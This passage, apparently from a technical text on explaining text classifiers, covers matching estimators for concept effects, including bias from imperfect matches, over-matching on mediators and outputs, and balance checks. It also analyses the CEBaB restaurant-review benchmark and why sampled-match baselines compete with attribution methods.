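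The differences between matched examples partly cancel, because neighbours lie on all sides. But poor-food reviews become rarer as service improves. If service is measured on a fine scale, the nearest poor-food partner for a good-food review with excellent service will therefore more often have slightly worse service than slightly better. The worse service lowers the partner's output, so the estimated effect of food is too large. Averaged over repeated samples, the bias is in general of order N^(−2/k). With ten variables, 100 times as many examples reduce it by a factor of 2.5. Randomising the treatment would not improve this rate.

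A much larger candidate set helps if the researcher only needs the effect for a small group of examples. The bias is negligible if the number of candidates grows faster than the group's size to the power k/2, where k is the number of matching variables. For 100 reviews and four variables, that suggests a pool well above 100² = 10,000. For ten variables, it suggests more than 100⁵, or ten billion, which is more than any corpus of restaurant reviews will contain. These figures are only rough guides, because the condition describes a growth rate and not an exact pool size.

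The alternative is the regression correction for imperfect partners described earlier, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1973. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, tested it in simulations modelled on the job-training data. The corrected estimator compared well with simple matching and with regression on bias, total error and how often its confidence intervals contained the true effect. If the regression is flexible enough, the correction makes the bias negligible in large samples, even with several continuous variables.

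This affects how many partners to use. For a single continuous variable, Abadie and Imbens calculate that matching each example to one partner gives a variance less than 50% above the lowest achievable, and that using five partners reduces the excess to below 10%. But the extra partners are further away, and Hui and Chan (2026) point out in *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* that including them can add considerable bias when the regression is wrong. They instead keep one partner per example, then match each unused candidate to its own nearest example. This lowers the variance and keeps the bias of the same order.

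A researcher who only needs an average effect can also do without close pairs. *Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance* (2019) studies methods that choose two groups whose confounders have nearly the same distribution overall, and finds that these methods can reach the best possible accuracy in large samples, whereas nearest-neighbour matching does not. This doesn't improve the estimate of the individual effect for the lobster review, because the review's partner may still be a poor match.

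### When there is no partner

Some examples have no acceptable match in any sample the researcher could realistically collect, and dropping them changes which effect is estimated. Suppose the corpus lacked its ten reviews with poor food and good service, and good food added 2.0 stars when service was good but only 1.0 when it was poor. The true average effect over the remaining 90 reviews would be (40 × 2.0 + 50 × 1.0) / 90 = 1.44 stars. Exact matching would have to drop the 40 reviews that praise both food and service, because none of the remaining reviews pairs poor food with good service. Its estimate from the other 50 would be 1.0 stars, which is correct for restaurants with poor service but 0.44 stars too low if reported as the effect for the whole corpus.

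Relaxing the match keeps all 90 reviews but gets the effect wrong for 40 of them. As before, their nearest poor-food partners also have poor service, which gives an effect of 3.0 stars instead of 2.0. The estimated average is 1.89 stars, which is 0.44 too high. In this corpus, dropping reviews instead happens to make the estimate too low by the same amount. However, a researcher who drops reviews can report how many and of what kind, while the bias from relaxed matches can't be seen in the final estimate.

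Zhang and colleagues raised their limit on the distance between embeddings to 0.2343, the point at which every 2017 paper had at least one match. For comparison, the best match for a paper on machine reading comprehension, another paper on the same task, was at a distance of 0.104. The looser limit meant that the estimate still covered all the 2017 papers, but the researchers acknowledge that many matches were less similar than they would have liked. They also reused some papers heavily. One 2018 paper about an optimisation algorithm served as a match 55 times, so its reviewers had a disproportionate influence on the result.

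A detailed description of the text can cause the shortage of partners by itself. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study how a property of a text affects its readers, which is the concept-effect problem with a human reader in place of the classifier. A representation of the full text contains the confounders, but it also contains the words that express the concept, such as "rude" or "friendly". It can therefore separate texts with the concept from texts without it, and texts on the two sides no longer overlap. They prove a bound on the damage:

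share of texts with propensity scores between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the concept from the representation. If a classifier has a 1% error rate, at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, even if the confounders alone would have allowed plenty of overlap.

Their remedy is to mask the words that define the concept before computing the representation. In 1,000 simulations with topic models and a true effect of 0.5, the full representation gave 99.98% of documents scores outside the 0.1 to 0.9 range. Masking cut this to 1.7%. With the full representation, a propensity-weighted estimate was off by 0.09, hardly better than the raw comparison's 0.11. Masking reduced the error to less than 0.01. They also tried LEACE, a method that removes everything in a representation that predicts the concept linearly.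 It restored the overlap completely, but the error was 0.11, the same as the raw comparison's, because confounders also predict the concept and LEACE had erased them too.

These experiments used weighting and regression, but nearest-neighbour matching should have a related problem. If a researcher embeds the whole lobster review and looks for the closest review with friendly service, the search will tend to return reviews that barely praise the waiter, because warm praise changes the embedding more. The estimate would then measure the effect of a smaller change in service than intended. Masking requires a list of the words that express a concept. Such a list is feasible for plain sentiment words, which Neubrander and colleagues used, but harder to make when a diner describes a waiter's rudeness without using words that express it directly.

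### Holding mediators fixed

Closer matches can bias the estimate of a concept's total effect if they also match on variables that the concept affects. In the CV-screening example, suppose that being one gender rather than the other adds 0.2 points to the score directly and raises the share of applicants with a degree from 20% to 80%, and that a degree adds 0.5 points. Education then accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, so the total effect of gender is 0.5. A researcher who matches on everything available pairs applicants with the same education and estimates only the direct effect, 0.2. A larger candidate set makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.5.

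The estimate of 0.2 is correct as a direct effect but is less than half the total effect, so an auditor who reads it as the total effect could conclude that gender hardly matters. Matching on confounders alone gives the total effect. Some partners will then have a degree and some will not, in the proportions that changing gender would produce. This makes any single pair noisier but leaves the average unbiased.

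A researcher matching on labels can leave education out of the match, but one matching on embeddings cannot, because an embedding of the personal statement reflects education along with everything else. A loose match on the embedding might remove half of the difference in education, giving an estimate of 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. This is neither the direct nor the total effect, and the researcher cannot convert it into either without knowing how much of the difference remains.

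### Matching on the model's own output

The extreme case of over-matching is choosing partners with the same output, which makes every difference f(x_j) − f(x) zero, whatever the model responds to. Matching on a feature that closely tracks the output has much the same effect.

The corpus shows the pull. Pair each review with the one that has the opposite food and the closest output, ignoring service:

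| Review (food, service) | Output | Closest with opposite food | Output | Estimated effect of good food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × good, good | 4.5 | poor, good | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 × good, poor | 3.5 | poor, good | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 × poor, good | 2.5 | good, poor | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 × poor, poor | 1.5 | good, poor | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The average is 1.8 instead of 2.0 because the search offsets a change in food with an opposite change in service. This small corpus has only four possible outputs, which limits the bias. In a real pool, differences in wording make the outputs more varied, so the search has many more ways to offset a change, and the estimate can fall much closer to zero.

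A researcher could make this mistake by using the explained model's own final layer as the embedding, since that layer holds little except what the model needs for its prediction. An embedding tuned to predict the star rating, which researchers tested in 2026, carries a similar risk. So does matching on the reviewer's own rating, because an accurate classifier's output follows it closely. Stuart's rule that matches should be chosen without looking at outcomes applies to all three cases, even though the researcher never looks at an output directly. The safest embedding comes from a model that has not learned from the explained model or its labels.

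This bias is in the opposite direction to the bias from confounding in the corpus, which makes the raw comparison too high. The estimate could therefore fall after matching because the confounding is gone or because the matches have removed part of the effect itself.

### Checking the matches

The basic check is a balance table, which lists each confounder's average in the two matched groups. It has a weakness that the misread service labels make plain:

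| Share with good service | Good-food group | Poor-food group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before matching, true labels | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Before matching, predicted labels | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| After matching, predicted labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| After matching, true labels | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The matched groups are perfectly balanced by construction on the labels used for matching, but they still differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on the true labels, more than twice the limit of 0.25 that Stuart gives for regression adjustment. The balance table therefore needs to include at least some information that the matching did not use. Hand labels for a random sample of the matched pairs would be enough, and features that a program can count, such as length or exclamation marks, are easy to add. An imbalance in a mediator is not a problem if the target is the total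 effect.

Independent information is not always available. Zhang and colleagues planned to check balance on the keywords that authors attached to their papers, but authors chose from 15 general keywords in 2017 and used 1,748 much narrower ones in 2018, so the two years weren't comparable. The researchers relied on human judges instead. *Matching with Text Data* fits a model that predicts match quality from the computed distances, so that people do not have to read every pair.

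The right limit on match distance is rarely obvious, so the researcher can repeat the estimate at several limits and report how many examples each one leaves unmatched. If the estimate changes as the limit tightens, either the distant matches were biasing it or the examples that dropped out had different effects. To tell which, the researcher can compare the estimates across limits using only the examples that still have matches at the tightest limit. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of matches per paper and the threshold for grouping similar papers, and every setting gave a smaller drop in scores than the unadjusted estimate of −0.25.

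Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. The supplement to *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020) includes one, along with balance checks, for a study of whether articles by women receive fewer citations. For additive outputs, the product formula gives a rough version. Suppose matching gives good ambiance an effect of 0.3 stars. A hidden feature worth one star would account for all of it if the feature's share were 0.3 higher in one matched group than in the other. The ambiance result would be fragile, because service in the corpus is a stronger confounder than that, worth one star with a raw difference of 0.6. A hidden confounder as strong as service would reduce the estimated food effect only from 2.28 stars to 1.68.

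This analysis is easier for classifiers than for drug trials, where a doctor can only guess how much an unmeasured trait affects recovery. A researcher who suspects that exclamation marks matter can add some to a few hundred reviews and run the classifier again to measure the first factor in the product, their effect on the output. The researcher can then count the exclamation marks in each matched group to get the second factor, the difference between the groups. Both steps are harder for a diner's mood, so the analysis has to use a range of plausible values.

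## The 2022 restaurant-review benchmark and the success of a sampled match

Balance tables and sensitivity analyses can cast doubt on an estimate, but they cannot show how far it is from the true effect. Measuring that error requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and few researchers comparing explanation methods for text classifiers had such pairs before 2022. According to Abraham and colleagues, most earlier comparisons only checked whether methods agreed with one another, and those that used a ground truth often relied on synthetic texts or rule-based edits. Their benchmark, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), provides enough real reviews with human edits to score several methods on the same task.

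### Building the benchmark

The reviews come from OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site. Christopher Potts, one of CEBaB's creators, downloaded a large collection in 2010, and CEBaB uses a sample of 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants in the United States. In early 2022, workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk expanded the sample to 15,089 texts in three steps.

1. A worker received a review and a goal, such as making the service positive or removing any opinion of it. The worker rewrote the review to meet the goal and kept everything else the same, for $0.25 per edit.
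2. Five workers judged whether the text was positive or negative about a concept or gave no opinion of it (unknown).
3. Five workers gave the whole text a rating from one to five stars.

A label counts if at least three of the five workers chose it. By this standard, 99% of the edits met their goal and 88% of the texts have an agreed star rating. Many of the edits were substantial. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of characters each edit changed by the length of the longer text, and the distribution of this ratio peaks near 0.28 and 0.77.

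The unit of comparison is the *edit pair*, two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. A pair can consist of an original and its edit or of two edits. For the lobster review, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" form a pair in which food changes from negative to unknown. CEBaB has 9,768 edit pairs, and the number per concept ranges from 1,613 for noise to 3,505 for food.

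All versions of a review belong to the same split of the data, so no test text has another version in the training set. The inclusive training set has 11,728 texts, with both originals and edits. The exclusive training set has 1,755 texts, with only one version of each review. A classifier trained on both the rude-waiter and friendly-waiter versions of a review could learn the effect of service directly from the comparison, which ordinary data sets do not offer. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive set.

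### The reference effects

The table shows the average change in BERT's predicted star rating over the edit pairs. The numbers in brackets are the average changes in the crowdworkers' ratings.

| Concept | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Positive to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 (1.84) | 1.00 (1.37) | −0.82 (−1.02) |
| Service | 1.42 (0.98) | 0.89 (0.91) | −0.45 (−0.53) |
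| Ambiance | 1.27 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.91) | −0.50 (−0.50) |
| Noise | 0.75 (0.72) | 0.44 (0.48) | −0.23 (−0.47) |

Food affects ratings most and noise least, for both BERT and people. Complaints also affect ratings more than praise does. Removing a complaint about the service raises BERT's rating by 0.89 stars, while removing praise for it lowers the rating by 0.45. A change from bad to good service affects BERT's ratings about one and a half times as much as people's, and a good explanation of BERT should reproduce this larger effect.

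Abraham and colleagues scored each explanation method on one edit pair at a time, using the three distances introduced earlier, and then averaged the errors. They didn't use the averages above, which describe the classifier, to score the methods.

### Approx: one match drawn at random

The baseline, Approx, estimates the effect by sampling another diner's review:

Approx(x, C → c′) = f(x_m) − f(x)

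To find the match x_m, Approx first uses a separate classifier to predict the four concept labels of x. It then replaces the target label with c′ and keeps the other three. Finally, it randomly draws an original review whose predicted labels equal this new combination. For the lobster review and a change to friendly service, it could draw any review with good food, good ambiance, good service and no opinion of the noise.

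Approx is exact matching as described earlier, but with a single random partner and with predicted labels instead of true ones. In Abraham and colleagues' own causal graph, matching on the other three concepts is back-door adjustment, so they understate what Approx does when they list it among the methods that do not control for confounders.

Approx needs predicted labels partly because the workers did not label every text for every concept. Only 9,541 of the 15,089 texts have judgements on noise. The sample record in Abraham and colleagues' repository, a complaint about an overbooked restaurant, has none on food or ambiance.

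On the test texts, the label classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the network. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found, and its maximum is 1.) As a rough guide, if each prediction were right 87% of the time and the errors were independent, all four labels would be right for 57% of reviews, and both reviews in a match would have all their labels right only about a third of the time. Many matches must therefore differ from the counterfactual text in a concept they were supposed to share, which is the labelling bias described in the previous section.

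The candidate pool is also small. Four concepts with three values each make 81 combinations, so even all 2,299 originals would average only about 28 reviews per combination, and unusual combinations would have far fewer.

### The six rivals

Abraham and colleagues compared Approx with six published methods, two of which were described earlier. CONEXP is the group difference, and the S-Learner is the regression on concept labels. The S-Learner gets its labels from the same classifiers as Approx. Neither CONEXP nor the S-Learner requires access to the explained model beyond its outputs.

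The other four methods use the model's internal representation of the text or retrain the model.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) finds a direction in the representation that separates texts expressing an opinion on a concept from texts that express none. It then calculates how quickly each class's score changes as the representation moves in that direction. The original method reports the share of inputs for which the score rises. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues instead used the rate of change, squashed to between −1 and 1 to make it comparable with a change in probability.

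ConceptSHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It measures how much the model's output changes when a concept's direction is added to those of a set of other concepts, then takes a weighted average over all such sets. The original version measures the change in accuracy, while the adapted version measures the change in class probabilities.

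Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a form of concept erasure. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, although the concept could no longer be predicted better than chance after four or five.

CausaLM also removes the concept, but by retraining the language model. An adversarial training task penalises the network for keeping information about the target concept, while another task makes it keep information about the concept most strongly correlated with the target. A new classifier on top of the retrained network gives the counterfactual prediction.

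The comparison put some methods at a disadvantage. There are four concepts with six directed changes each, and the scores average over all 24 changes. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the removal of a concept, which covers eight of them. TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive no information about the intended change, so they cannot distinguish an improvement in service from a deterioration. This is a large part of why they ranked low.

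### Which method won on which measure

The errors below are averages over five training runs of BERT, classifying reviews from one to five stars (lower is better). The random baseline is the difference between two random probability vectors.

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
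| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The S-Learner is clearly best on L2 distance, and Approx is clearly best on norm difference. INLP has the lowest cosine distance, but its lead over Approx is 0.02 and its score varied by 0.03 between runs, so this counts as a tie. On L2 distance, Approx is hardly better than CONEXP, which does not use the review.

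Abraham and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other classifiers: RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT; GPT-2, a small language model from 2019; and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. They also tested two coarser tasks. The three-way task sorts reviews into negative (one or two stars), neutral (three) and positive (four or five), and the two-way task drops the neutral reviews. Four classifiers, three tasks and three measures make 36 comparisons.

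| Measure | Five star ratings | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | S-Learner for all four classifiers | Approx for BERT, TCAV and INLP for RoBERTa, S-Learner and TCAV for GPT-2, CausaLM for the LSTM | Approx for all four |
| Cosine distance | INLP for BERT and RoBERTa, Approx and S-Learner for GPT-2 and the LSTM | S-Learner for all four, level with Approx for RoBERTa | CONEXP for all four |
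| Norm difference | Approx, except S-Learner for GPT-2 | Approx for all four, level with S-Learner for GPT-2 | Approx for all four |

Approx is best or joint best on norm difference in 11 of 12 cases and on L2 distance in five, and it ties for best on cosine distance in three. Its weakest result is an L2 distance of 0.86 for the LSTM with five star ratings, which is worse than five of the six other methods.

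The main text of the CEBaB paper calls Approx the best method at capturing both the direction and the magnitude of effects. For BERT, this is fair if direction is measured by cosine distance, where Approx nearly ties with INLP, and magnitude by norm difference. But the claim does not account for L2 distance, the only one of the three measures that reflects both direction and magnitude. By L2 distance, the S-Learner did better than Approx on five-star ratings for every classifier, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

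The same pattern appears in a later table by Wu and colleagues, who pooled the best CEBaB score of any method for each classifier and measure. The S-Learner's score equals the pooled best on L2 distance for all four classifiers, and on all three measures for GPT-2. Averaging the three distances doesn't produce an overall winner either:

| Mean of the three distances, five star ratings | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
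|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| S-Learner | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Approx was therefore the best of the seven methods at estimating the size of an effect. On five-star ratings, the S-Learner came closest to the whole vector, and no method had a clear lead on direction. A broader pattern is better supported than any single winner. In 32 of the 36 comparisons, the best or joint-best score went to Approx, the S-Learner or CONEXP, which use only concept labels and the classifier's outputs. Methods that used the network's internals or retrained it were the sole best in only four. These results support the summary by Toker and colleagues that many popular methods often do no better than naive matching on concepts, but not a much stronger claim.

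### Why the cosine scores need caution

Wu and colleagues added a control that replaces the match with any review from the training set, chosen at random without regard to its concepts. With five star ratings, it had a lower cosine distance than Approx for all four classifiers:

| Classifier | Cosine: random review | Cosine: Approx | Norm difference: random review | Norm difference: Approx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
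| BERT | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The random review also beat the best cosine score of every method in the original comparison, including INLP's 0.59 for BERT, even though it ignores the concept and so cannot have found its effect. This is partly because the estimate and the reference effect both subtract the same f(x), so both tend to point away from the current prediction, whatever the other review contains. A lead of a few hundredths on cosine distance is therefore weak evidence for any method. On norm difference, Approx beat the random review every time, which suggests that the concept labels help it estimate the size of an effect.

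In the two-way task, cosine distance measures only whether the estimate has the right sign. The two class probabilities sum to one, so a change in one is always the opposite of the change in the other, and the cosine distance is 0 if the sign is right and 2 if it is wrong. Approx averaged 0.75 for BERT, so it got the sign wrong in more than a third of cases. Yet its L2 distance was 0.19, against 0.31 for the S-Learner. This can happen if most edits hardly change the output of a two-way classifier whose probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, because a sign error then adds very little to the L2 distance.

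### What the benchmark cannot show

The scores measure how well the methods estimate effects on single reviews. Abraham and colleagues also define average effects, but did not test how well the methods estimate them. Much of the noise from Approx's random matches would cancel in an average, so its ranking could be quite different for average effects. An auditor cannot use these tables to determine how much a classifier responds to service in general.

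The reference effects contain errors, because two careful edits of the same review towards the same goal can produce different effects. Even a perfect estimator would therefore not score zero. In 176 cases, two workers made such a pair of edits. Most pairs differed by no more than one star in their agreed rating, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that the errors are modest. But one star is more than BERT's average response to noise in the restaurant (0.75).

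Some edits also changed more than the concept. One pair in the development set is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The label for ambiance changes from negative to unknown, and the rating jumps from one star to five. The benchmark counts the whole jump as the effect of no longer mentioning the ambiance, although the edit reversed the diner's opinion of the entire visit. A method that estimates the effect of ambiance correctly scores worse on such pairs, though it is unclear how often they occur. Toker and colleagues later objected to human edits as a reference altogether, so they built the simulated benchmark discussed later.

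CEBaB also covers only one task, judging the sentiment of short restaurant reviews. Its four concepts do not influence one another, so results on it cannot show whether a method estimates a total effect or a direct one.

The sample of reviews is not representative even of restaurants. All the original reviews date from 2010, nearly half are about Italian restaurants, and more than half have two-star ratings. In the benchmark's datasheet, Abraham and colleagues describe it as highly limited for real-world text analysis and say they made no effort to cover cuisines or regions evenly. They endorse it only for sentiment analysis research and for testing explanation methods.

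The classifiers were small even for 2022, and not especially accurate on the five-star task. BERT and RoBERTa reached F1 scores of 0.70 and the LSTM reached 0.60, although all four classifiers exceeded 0.9 on the two-way task. The 2022 results therefore do not show whether the same ranking holds for large language models given written instructions to classify a text. In 2023 Gat and colleagues still called CEBaB the only established benchmark for causal explanation methods, and they used it to test two such models.

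## Why a sampled match can beat attribution methods

Abraham and colleagues attribute the methods' ranking mainly to the information each one receives. Approx and the S-Learner receive the intended change, such as service from negative to positive, and the predicted labels of all four concepts. CONEXP receives only the change. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM receive neither. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it by varying one method's information while keeping everything else the same.

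Two comparisons come close to such a test. The first is between CONEXP and the S-Learner. CONEXP is roughly equivalent to a regression on the target label alone, so the difference between them reflects the value of the other three labels. With five star ratings, the S-Learner's errors are lower by 0.06 to 0.10 on every distance and for all four classifiers. In the second, Wu and colleagues replaced the match with a random review. Dropping the labels in this way raised the norm difference by 0.05 to 0.12 but lowered the cosine distance. So labels are useful, but they can't account for the whole gap between Approx and TCAV, which is 0.39 on cosine distance for BERT.

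### What the missing direction costs

If a method returns nearly the same vector for the rude-waiter and friendly-waiter versions of a review, its cosine distances from the true effects average about 1. The true effects of switching between the versions are opposite, so if one distance is 1 − a, the other is about 1 + a. TCAV's cosine distance lies between 0.99 and 1.02 for every classifier and task. Its concept direction separates reviews that mention the service from reviews that don't, without distinguishing good service from bad.

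Most of the missing information can be inferred from the text, however. If the review calls the waiter rude, both possible changes (to friendly or to unmentioned) should raise the rating, and if it calls the waiter friendly, both should lower it. The direction is unclear only when the review doesn't mention service, which accounts for two of the six possible changes. This may be why INLP does well on cosine distance without being given the direction. Erasing a complaint moves the output up and erasing praise moves it down, so erasure can get the sign right for the other four changes.

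### Scores that are not differences between outputs

The reference effect is a difference between two lists of probabilities, whereas TCAV's score is a squashed slope. A slope of 0.5, for example, gives a score of 0.46. In a two-way classifier, raising the log-odds by 0.5 moves a probability of 50% to 62%, but moves 99% only to 99.4%. The same score would correspond to an effect of 0.12 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

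TCAV's estimates also appear to have been tiny. If a method always estimated zero effect, its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the length of the reference effect. TCAV nearly fits this pattern for BERT (0.82 and 0.78), and CausaLM fits it for the LSTM, with 0.76 on both and a cosine distance of 1.00. On the three-way task, CausaLM had the best L2 distance for the LSTM, apparently by predicting almost no change. TCAV's good L2 scores on that task follow the same pattern. For these classifiers, hardly any method had a better L2 distance than an estimate of zero effect would have had.

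ConceptSHAP has a different mismatch, because a Shapley value divides up the present output instead of comparing it with another one. The corpus of 100 invented reviews makes the difference concrete. The average output is 3.0 stars. Knowing only that the service was good raises the best prediction to 4.1, knowing only that the food was good raises it to 4.3, and knowing both gives 4.5. Good service therefore contributes 1.1 stars if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second:

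| Concept | Added first | Added second | Shapley value | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Good service | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to the 1.5 stars by which this review exceeds the average, as Shapley values should. But food's contribution is only slightly larger than service's, although its effect is twice as large. When service comes first, its contribution also reflects the good food that usually accompanies it. Wu and colleagues count ConceptSHAP among the few attribution methods with a causal interpretation, but its scores are still not concept effects.

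Erasure does produce a difference between outputs, though only for the removal of a concept. BERT's average responses to service show how far even a perfect eraser would get:

| Change in service | True average effect | Perfect erasure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to unknown | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Positive to unknown | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Negative to positive | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Positive to negative | −1.42 | −0.45 | 0.97 |
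| Unknown to positive | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Unknown to negative | −0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

The average error is 0.47 stars, about half the 0.92 that an answer of "no effect" would give.

### Running the real model on real text

Approx gets both of its outputs by running the explained model on reviews that people wrote. Abraham and colleagues suspect that this close connection to the original model helps, since INLP also has it and did better than CausaLM on several measures. CausaLM subtracts the original model's output from that of a retrained network, so its estimate includes any other difference between the two networks. But the connection can't be essential, because the S-Learner never runs the model when it makes an estimate, and it beat Approx on L2 distance with five star ratings.

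A second advantage of real text is that it is the kind of input the model was built for. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) describe the problems with deleting a concept from an image classifier's input or internal representation. Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind or damage other concepts, and the result may be unlike anything the network produces for a real image. The network can behave erratically on such inputs. They cite earlier research in which a model behaved differently on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features from the explanation method. A matched review avoids this problem, but it differs from the original in the dish, the evening and the author as well as the service.

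### The error of a match and of a regression

Some algebra helps to weigh that price. Take a single output, such as the expected star rating, and group the reviews by their concept labels. For a review in group c, write

f(x) = m_c + ε

where m_c is the group's average output and the residual ε is everything particular to this review. Let the counterfactual text have output m_c′ + ε′ and the match have output m_c′ + ε_m. All residuals have variance s². The match comes from another diner, so its residual is independent of the other two. The residuals of the review and its own counterfactual have correlation ρ, because they share an author, a style and perhaps a lobster.

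The true effect is m_c′ − m_c + ε′ − ε. Subtracting it from each estimate gives the errors:

| Estimator | Estimate | Error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random match | f(x_m) − f(x) | ε_m − ε′ | 2s² |
| Average of K matches | mean of f(x_m) − f(x) | mean of ε_m − ε′ | s²(1 + 1/K) |
| Regression with correct averages | m_c′ − m_c | ε − ε′ | 2s²(1 − ρ) |
| Same regression, minus the actual output | m_c′ − f(x) | −ε′ | s² |

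Suppose reviews like the lobster one average 3.8 stars, and those that also have friendly service average 4.6. The lobster review gets 4.0, its counterfactual would get 4.7, and a randomly drawn match gets 4.3. The true effect is 0.7, compared with estimates of 0.3 from the match and 0.8 from the regression.

Under these assumptions, a correct regression does at least as well as one random match whenever ρ is zero or more. It can't predict what is special about the lobster review, but it adds no noise from the pizza review. Averaging over several matches at most halves the squared error of a single match, and a regression beats even an unlimited number of matches if ρ exceeds 0.5. Gat and colleagues tested this averaging on real reviews in 2023.

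The variant in the last row of the table is the S-Learner baseline in *MCCE* (2024), a paper on explanations with missing concept information. Subtracting the actual output is better than subtracting the fitted one when ρ is below 0.5 and worse when it is above. Adding ρ times the review's residual to m_c′ − f(x) would beat both, with a squared error of s²(1 − ρ²), but estimating ρ requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept.

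On a five-star rating scale, the S-Learner has a lower L2 distance for all four classifiers, which is consistent with the algebra. The size of its lead implies a ρ between 0.1 and 0.3, but this estimate is rough because the labels contain errors, the regression is not exactly right, and the benchmark averages distances rather than squared distances.

### Why the regression still loses on some measures

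On the two-way task, Approx has an L2 distance of 0.19 for BERT and the S-Learner has 0.31, the reverse of what the algebra predicts. The reason could be that a logistic regression on concept labels assumes each label shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, so it misses cases in which poor service reduces the benefit of good food.

Errors in predicted labels hurt both methods, but in different ways. If a review's food label is wrong, Approx looks for a match in the wrong group, and the whole effect of food can enter the estimate. The regression uses the same wrong food label in both of the predictions it subtracts, so most of the error cancels. A wrong label for the target concept hurts the regression more than it hurts Approx. If a review of a rude waiter is labeled "friendly", changing the label to "friendly" leaves the regression with two identical predictions and an estimated effect of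 zero, whereas Approx still subtracts the review's actual output. It is unknown which problem is worse in CEBaB.

Even a perfect regression with perfect labels can lose, because averaging distances isn't the same as averaging squared errors. Suppose a two-way classifier gives outputs of exactly 0 or 1. It calls half of the good-food, poor-service reviews positive and 90% of the good-food, good-service ones. Let the carry-over from each review to its counterfactual be as strong as possible, so that better service never turns a positive prediction negative. Improving the service then changes the output by 1 for 40% of reviews and by nothing for the rest. The regression estimates 0.4 for everyone, which is never correct. Averaged over both directions of the change, the errors are:

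| Estimator | Average distance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect regression | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| One random match | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "No effect" every time | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A match is often exactly right but sometimes completely wrong. Squaring the errors would give the large ones much more weight, but the benchmark's L2 distance doesn't square them. The LSTM's real scores on the two-way task follow the same order as the example, with Approx at 0.20, CausaLM's near-zero estimates at 0.28 and the S-Learner at 0.32. The example doesn't prove that this mechanism produced those scores, but it shows that the same order can arise without any flaw in the regression.

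Norm difference favours matching for another reason. A regression predicts the average effect in a group, and individual effects are more spread out than their average. In the notation above, with D for the gap between the group averages, the mean squared sizes are:

- D² + 2s²(1 − ρ) for the true effect
- D² + 2s² for one match
- D² for the regression

If D and s are both 0.5 and ρ is 0.3, the typical sizes (the square roots) are 0.77, 0.87 and 0.50. The match is nearer because its noise is about the right size, even if it points the wrong way. Suppose a concept raises the output by 0.5 for half of the reviews and lowers it by 0.5 for the others. Random guesses of +0.5 and −0.5 would get a perfect norm difference, while the correct average of zero would be off by 0.5 every time. Approx's strongest results in CEBaB are on norm difference, so noise probably explains part of its success there.

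The fitted regression may shrink effects further. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026), a study of marketing data, says the S-Learner pulls estimates towards zero, accepting some bias for lower variance. How much it does so depends on how well the target label predicts the outcome. In an example by Künzel and colleagues with a strong treatment effect, 97.5% of the trees in a random forest split on the treatment label first, so the forest was unlikely to overlook it. By the same logic, a tree-based S-Learner would be more likely to miss the effect of a restaurant's noise than the effect of its food. CEBaB's S-Learner is a logistic regression, and it is unclear how large the problem is for that model.

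### Whether the comparison is fair

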